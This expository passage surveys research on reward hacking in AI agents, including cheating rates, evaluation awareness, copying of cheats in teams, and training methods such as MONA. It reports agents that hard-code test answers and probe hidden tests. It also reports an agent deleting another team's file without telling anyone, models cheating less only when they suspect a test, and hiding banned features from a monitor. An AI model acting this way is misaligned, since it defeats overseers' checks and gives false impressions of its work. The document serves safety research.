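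The gap between this 1.3% and the 30% on RE-Bench may not be due to hidden grading, because the models, tasks and definitions also differ. *OWE-Bench* also has unusually strong defences, so its low rate partly reflects how few weaknesses were left to find. Before accepting a task, its designers told agents to maximise their scores without doing the work, and gave some of them the grader's source code. They accepted only 26 of roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks.

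Hidden grading also did not stop agents from fitting their work to the cases they could see. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could make the comparison, finished work scored 18 points higher on the visible example cases than on the hidden ones. Among software attempts, one in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. When asked to forecast the difference from the record of each run, the models predicted only 5.5 points.

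This can be hard to distinguish from cheating. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote hard-coded shortcuts for functions in the public examples of one task, which Cole and colleagues list as an exploit. In the same task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them, which Cole and colleagues discuss as a failure to test widely enough. Both agents improved their visible scores without improving the product to match. Argon had the highest rate of exploit attempts (5.3%) and the largest gap between visible and hidden scores (35 points).

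The example cases were still useful. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the best visible score out of eight, its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than that of a random attempt, about half the gain they would have got by picking on hidden scores. But the more the visible scores overstated performance on a task, the less they helped to pick the best attempt (rank correlation −0.81), which makes them less useful for correction on those tasks.

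Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on two finished tasks and told some of them to keep a change only if it did better on the same example cases. These agents got no higher hidden scores than agents given a neutral instruction. In nearly nine out of ten continuations that made the work worse, the visible score stayed level or rose.

### Low cheating rates at the end of 2026

By December 2026, some models cheated very rarely in independent tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, maintains the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

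| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

These figures aren't comparable to GPT-5's 76% on *ImpossibleBench*, where cheating was the only way to pass. They also include behavior other than gaming a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent can do that without knowing anything about how it is scored.

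All the models faced the same scenarios, so the range from 0.8% to 18.6% must come from differences between the models, most likely in their training. It is harder to tell what the training taught. A model may avoid shortcuts because users do not want them, or because it has learned that graders often look for shortcuts and punish them. Either kind of model would behave well in a test that it recognises as a test.

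METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating would discourage cheating somewhat but also reward cheating that the monitor misses. It wrote that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully before concluding that developers had solved the problem.

### Following what the grader is believed to want

METR's tests of o3 had already suggested that a model can cheat even when it understands what the user wants. After o3 planned one of its exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also pointed out that o3 earned no reward for its scores in these evaluations. The habit presumably came from training on similar tasks.

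In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to measure that habit directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use, because a reward-seeking model acts like one that follows its developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

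Describing such a conflict in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised the test in one example and wrote its code in the style users were said to prefer. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
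2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

Write R(G_f, D_¬f) for how often a model does f when it believes that the grader G rewards f and the developer D prefers the opposite. The measure is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f),

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The swap matters because a model that hears only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and then follow it for their sake. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

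They then tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) from a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for capability, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
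|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. The 87% is close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. The large change was an improvement, and it came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. This improvement could encourage a developer, though it would last only as long as the model expected honesty to be rewarded.

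Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average, and a version that had learned to reward-hack shifted by 86 points.

These percentages do not describe the released version of o3, because it had safety training, and they are even less informative about the models of late 2026. Newer systems show some signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that internal signs of grader awareness appeared in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompts nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

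This complicates the case for hiding tests. The payroll agent cannot copy the answers to the ten held-out tests, but it can guess what those tests check, and its guess may determine how carefully it works. If it believes that the company runs only the four visible tests, it may store their answers. If it suspects that there are more, it may repair the formula. Hidden tests can therefore improve an agent's work without changing its motives. A determined agent may also try to find out what is hidden. Højmark and colleagues recount that in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

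### Telling a model that it is in a benchmark

In November 2026, the blogger peralice ran a small experiment to test whether a model cheats less when told that its conduct is being measured (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The experiment used a honeypot, a test environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

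| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted. The newer one cheated less to begin with, and the extra line removed most of the cheating that remained.

On one reading, the line told Fable 5.2 what the user wanted. Many tasks leave it unclear whether a shortcut is acceptable, and a model that learns someone is studying its behaviour could reasonably infer that the shortcut is not. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* cut GPT-5's cheating in much the same way, and following clearer instructions is not dishonest. The fall from 57% to 34% between the two models when the line was absent also fits this reading, because it suggests that Anthropic had made real progress.

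The results could also mean that Fable 5.2 had learned when cheating is likely to count against it. The line contained no information about the task or which solutions were acceptable. A model that avoids shortcuts for the user's sake should avoid them whether or not it is in a benchmark, but Fable 5.2 took one in a third of the runs without the line.

Two further observations by peralice favour this second reading. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a larger honeypot benchmark, and it cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet it did exploit the flaws in an ordinary coding task that nobody had built as a trap. When it did cheat in the honeypots, it sometimes described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code, so peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged honest runs.

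This evidence is thin. The figures in the table come from one environment, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing change in an earlier study. The ordinary coding task is a single case. peralice calls the work very tentative and has withdrawn the post's original title, which described the model as paranoid.

The effects of warning models about punishment are hard to interpret for the same reason. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no warning, they cheated in 33.0% of runs. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. The prompt both clarified the rules and told the models how the judge would treat a violation, so either could explain the drop. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated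 more with a warning than without one.

An experimenter could separate the two readings by telling the model that the user does not want the shortcut and that nobody will check. A model guided by what the user wants should still avoid the shortcut, while one guided by the grader would have less reason to. The result would be hard to interpret if the model did not treat the claim that nobody will check as true.

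If the second reading is right, published cheating rates could be too low by a wide margin. Suppose that Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in 40% of the runs without the extra line, and that suspicion affected it as much as being told. Its rate in the other 60% of runs, u, would then satisfy

0.34 = 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.6u,

which gives u = 52%, almost the same as the older model's rate. The 40% is invented, but suspicion of this kind is common. In Anthropic's audits of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company's report gives almost no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

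## Agents that learn from the outcomes they observe

An agent that works through many tasks sees how its earlier attempts turned out. If the results stay in its context (the text the model reads before each action), they can change what it does next without changing the model itself. Developers can also turn the results into rewards and train the model on them. Either way, the agent gets better at whatever worked before, which may have been cheating.

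### Learning within a context

In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described how learning from observed outcomes can go wrong without any training, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking happens when a model uses the observed effects of its outputs to improve a metric and makes side effects worse in the process. In one of their examples, an agent that writes Twitter posts to increase engagement looks back at its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. An agent can also change its plan after an error. For example, if a payment fails because an account is short of money, the agent might move money from another account without asking the owner.

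Suppose the company asks its payroll agent to reduce the number of queries from employees, and shows it the count each month. In the first month the agent rewrites the payslip in plainer language, and queries fall from 400 to 340. In the second month it moves the payroll office's email address to the back of the payslip, and queries fall to 250. If the agent judges its changes by the count, it will probably remove the address in the third month. Each count accurately measures a real effect, but the agent has learned to stop employees from reporting wrong deductions. A test that ended after the first month would have shown only the plainer payslip, so testing agents on single attempts can miss this kind of failure.

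### Cheats that recur

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured how cheating develops over a series of games. For their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, they connected text games to a small file system and planted exploits in it, such as a file containing the answer. Software records whether the agent opens the file, so nobody has to judge its intentions from a transcript.

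In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, guessing a hidden word each time, with all their earlier games in context. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did 20 of these ten-game runs. They often played several games before first opening a file that contained the answer. Once an agent had opened it, it almost always opened it again. Two other models never opened it in this set-up.

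The pattern that Roth and colleagues call "addictive" hacking has simpler explanations. Once an agent has found the file, it knows where to look, so cheating again takes less effort. Some of the pattern could also come from fixed differences between runs. If half the runs never opened the file and the other half opened it in 80% of games, the overall rate would be 40% and the rate after a first cheat would be 80%, even though no agent had changed its behaviour. The delay before the first cheat is better evidence that experience matters. An agent with a fixed tendency to cheat in nearly every game would usually have started in the first one, so either what the agent knew or what it was willing to do must have changed during the run.

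Losing may be part of that experience. In separate single-game tests on Wordle and two puzzles, most models cheated more often as the game got harder. Threatening to replace the agents if they lost had much less effect. They cheated about as often as when the prompt simply asked them to win, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated slightly less. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating in every model but did not eliminate it.

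### Learning from other agents' results

Agents that work in teams can also learn from results they did not produce. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, so each had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions again prohibited. Most agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where the label "accepted" marked any program that had passed the visible tests.

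In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of 408 team agents cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Adding that sentence to the instructions for agents working alone raised their cheating rate to 44%, and removing it from the team instructions lowered the rate to 6% among agents with an empty record. The higher rate among team agents therefore came mostly from knowing the scoring rule rather than from working in a team.

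Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These figures come from live teams, where cheats are more likely to appear on problems that are easy to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied their number.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
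|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat greatly increased cheating in all three models, although the rise for GPT-5.6-luna, from 44% to 96%, was smaller than expected from the live teams. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

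An accepted cheat shows an agent how to cheat and suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid tried to separate these two effects by changing the label on the same code. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most agents also copied a planted cheat that was marked as rejected in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat.

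Approval therefore affects whether agents copy the cheat, but some copy it even after it is rejected, probably because it is the only program in the record that passes every test, which an agent can confirm by running the tests itself. Seeing honest attempts fail had a similar but smaller effect. Of the agents that saw six teammates submit correct code and fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those whose record was empty.

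The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to new problems only under some conditions. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

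Warnings worked best before a cheat had succeeded. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted". Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Four-fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and an agent could pass these tasks only by cheating, so the percentages would be much lower in ordinary work. But because Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time, the experiments are good evidence that seeing a cheat succeed can cause an agent to cheat. The agents saw a real consequence of their teammates' actions, the verdict of a faulty check, and learned from it to satisfy the check.

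### Training on a reward that leaves something out

Training can make such lessons permanent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. In some of them, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden score tracks what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and didn't show the kind of gap between them that training produced.

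In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent should complete laps of a circuit, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step on and off a single arrow. The table compares the two largest trained models with a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle.

| Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Completes laps (Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the puzzle) | 24 | 48 |
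| Steps on and off one arrow (7B and 14B models after training) | about 22 | about 0 |

The observed reward was almost the same for stepping on and off the arrow as for completing laps. Training again compared several attempts. Stepping on and off the arrow was easy to discover and earned more reward than aimless wandering, so training reinforced it. None of the attempts completed laps, so training could not reinforce that.

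In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut through a penalised tile. The observed reward includes the penalty only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. The 14B model finished with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Two of the three 7B runs each finished with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. Training improved the hidden score too, and the larger model did better on both measures. But the observed reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score at both sizes, because the agents kept taking the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

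Çağatan and Zhao then extended the agent's view of its own past from 2 steps to 10, hoping it would notice when it was exploiting the reward. It settled on the same shortcut. This makes sense because the shortcut is not an error by the observed reward, so seeing it more clearly gives the agent no more reason to avoid it. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome, and rewarding individual steps more precisely did not change it.

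Training worked better on a puzzle where the observed reward matched the designers' goal and the layout changed between training and testing. But a matching reward was not always enough. In Island Navigation, the smaller models mistook water for the goal and learned to walk into it, which ended the game early and lost them fewer points than wandering about. Premise 4 held here because the agents saw the result of every move, but premise 2 failed because they misunderstood what they had reached.

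The prompts in these experiments did not describe the goal, so the agents had to infer it. When Çağatan and Zhao told the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. An agent whose prompt states the goal might therefore learn something different from the same rewards.

### What reasoning training carries over

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar effect in general-purpose models. They compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by using reinforcement learning to train the first to reason, mainly on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

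The researchers tested the models in eight new settings. In one, the agent has to complete a list of data-entry tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The agent can report the problem or invent an answer that passes a simple format check. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

All four models gamed their tasks more often after the training, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. On average, the rate quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. The 32% probably understates the effect of reasoning training, because the earlier model in that pair had already learned to imitate the output of reasoning models.

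Greater ability explains some of the rise, because several of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated settings and sometimes did not get far enough to cheat. It is unclear whether the models learned to use exploits in the training tasks, or whether succeeding honestly on those tasks was enough to make them pursue scores more persistently. Longer reasoning after training had a smaller effect. All six models compared cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

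One of the four pairs, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, is especially relevant to the argument for learning from experience. Silver and Sutton cite R1 as an early success of that approach because it learned to solve problems from incentives instead of worked examples. R1 gamed its tasks 56% more often than V3, the model it came from. Silver and Sutton's proposal also includes a way to correct bad rewards, which R1's training did not test, so this result does not refute their proposal.

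### Correcting the reward as the agent learns

Silver and Sutton's proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward built from measurements of the world. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts how the reward combines those measurements. For a fitness assistant, a simple version would be

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ change in response to the user's satisfaction. (Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network, which could combine the measurements in more complicated ways.) If the assistant recommended so much walking that the user felt exhausted, the user would complain and the weight on steps would fall. A small amount of human feedback could thus guide a large amount of learning.

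Silver and Sutton compare this correction to the way people revise the targets they set for one another when someone games a target. They add that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, whereas a fixed system might carry on as before. They also suggest that learning from real-world experiments may slow how fast AI systems improve themselves, because the experiments take time. They accept that long-running agents would give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents which stop reasoning like people may be harder to understand.

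Byrnes objects to each part of the correction process.

- **The measurements.** An agent can raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Byrnes argues that every available combination of measurements has some dangerous exploit, so a system for choosing among them is choosing within a "100-dimensional snake pit".
- **The feedback.** If the user's approval determines the reward, a sufficiently capable agent could gain by pressuring or manipulating the user.
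- **The timing.** An agent plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The reward can correct that estimate only after the agent has acted. This is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function.

Silver argued on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes, that an agent whose overall goal is human well-being would change course as soon as it began to cause distress. He added that much research was still needed to make this safe. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and the two kept arguing there.

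Silver's answer is most convincing where the harm is visible and reversible. A user would notice an exhausting exercise plan and could have it changed the same day. The answer is less convincing for the paint shaker, because a user who checks only the step count would be pleased with the result. User feedback corrects only the errors that users can see, so this part of the proposal has the same weaknesses as the human judges covered earlier.

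The experiments in this section are only indirectly relevant to the dispute. Vaid's audit line is a small example of correcting a reward later, and most agents still copied the cheat. But Vaid did not retrain the agents on the corrected verdict, which is what Silver and Sutton would do. Byrnes's more extreme predictions concern future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are less likely to be secretly hostile because they learned much of their behaviour from human writing, so their good conduct is weak evidence against his argument.

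### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have proposed nearly the opposite approach, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It aims to stop agents from learning multi-step cheats, even ones that nobody can detect.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step t that leads to the largest total

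rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. If an early action makes a large reward possible ten steps later, training reinforces the early action as well. MONA removes every later term and favours the action with the largest

rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ.

The first part is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still follow long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

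Suppose the payroll agent first writes tests and then a program that must pass them. The company scores the tests for correctness, so thorough and trivial tests each earn 1.0. The overseer adds 0.2 for thorough tests. The program earns 0.6 on average against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
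| Thorough | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the total rewards across both steps (with no discount here) and teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests and teaches the agent to write thorough ones. The agent sees the same things and receives the same rewards under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning lets success in the second step reinforce the choice made in the first.

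### MONA's three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps each. The third was a small grid with longer sequences of moves.

| Environment | Task | Cheat that ordinary training taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests, then write a program to pass them | Correct but trivial tests, followed by poor programs | Lower training reward, better programs on held-out tests |
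| Loan application | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Hints at nationality through the wording | About the best score possible without using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera with a box, then push two boxes in | Pushes in one box |

In the researchers' invented loan data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained the ordinary way rarely triggered the monitor, but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. In its summary for a Welsh applicant with almost no money left after expenses, it described the debt-to-income ratio as "very low", but for an otherwise identical English applicant it warned about the lack of disposable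 income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's accuracy fell sharply, while that of the agent trained with MONA did not.

The camera environment shows how optimising reward over many steps can favour tampering. The camera ends the game when it sees a box enter the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If the intended route delivers one box in 10 steps, it scores 0.90. If the agent blocks the camera and delivers two boxes in 25 steps, it scores 1.75. An agent trained on total reward therefore blocks the camera. An agent trained with MONA has no reason to, because moving a box in front of the camera earns nothing at that step and the overseer sees no benefit in it.

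Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look and how accurate the approval was. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead was enough to complete the task. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed, but looking too far ahead made it tamper again. Even with a lot of noise, there was an intermediate number of steps at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

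MONA's protection failed when approval was based on real outcomes. In the loan environment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy picked up the hint.

Whether seeing outcomes helps a judge depends on what the outcomes measure, which explains why this result seems to conflict with the evidence from shopping chatbots. Those chatbots became more honest when raters learned the results of a purchase, because a customer who receives the wrong television learns something true about the advice. In the loan task, the measured outcome rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent, so seeing more of it strengthened the wrong incentive.

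### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably never have reinforced it. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover this kind of strategy. Byrnes points out that they treat this ability as a benefit, while Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a danger.

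MONA also does not prevent some kinds of cheating. An agent can still hard-code the expected answers when it writes its program, because that takes only one step. It can also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one. Developers have to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult if the agent is much more capable than the overseer.

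For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking. They developed it for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. The experiments are also small and use a language model that is now old. Byrnes considers the approach too limiting because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable agents will probably need long-term goals.

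### Who has to see the consequences

The two proposals rely on different parts of the argument that real consequences make agents more honest.

| Premise | Silver and Sutton's proposal | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The effects reach the agent | Essential, since late effects supply much of the reward | Useful while acting, but later effects do not reward earlier steps |
| 2. The agent finds and repairs errors | It can learn from consequences that nobody predicted | Training corrects only errors that show up at once or that the overseer foresees |
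| 3. The agent reports what it found | Users need accurate information to give useful feedback | A false report can still win approval, but training does not reward it for what it makes possible later |
| 4. The reward agrees with the effects | Users notice mistakes and correct the reward in time | The overseer judges single steps well, even if the total reward is flawed |

Silver and Sutton's proposal requires that both the agent and the user see the consequences of the agent's actions, and that the user see them before any damage is permanent. MONA requires an overseer who can predict the consequences from the action alone. Developers may still watch what happens to decide whether to keep using the agent, but if they base their approval on those results, they risk bringing back the incentive that MONA removes.

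Silver and Sutton's approach might base the payroll agent's reward on a year of queries and corrected payslips, with adjustments from the payroll manager. In April the agent could learn that hard-coding the £10,000 threshold had been a mistake, even if nobody had foreseen the problem. It could also learn to hide the payroll office's address, and would keep hiding it until the manager noticed. Under MONA, the manager would rate each change before anyone knew its effects. The manager would probably reject hiding the address, but the agent would learn to avoid hard-coding the threshold only if the manager had thought about next April.
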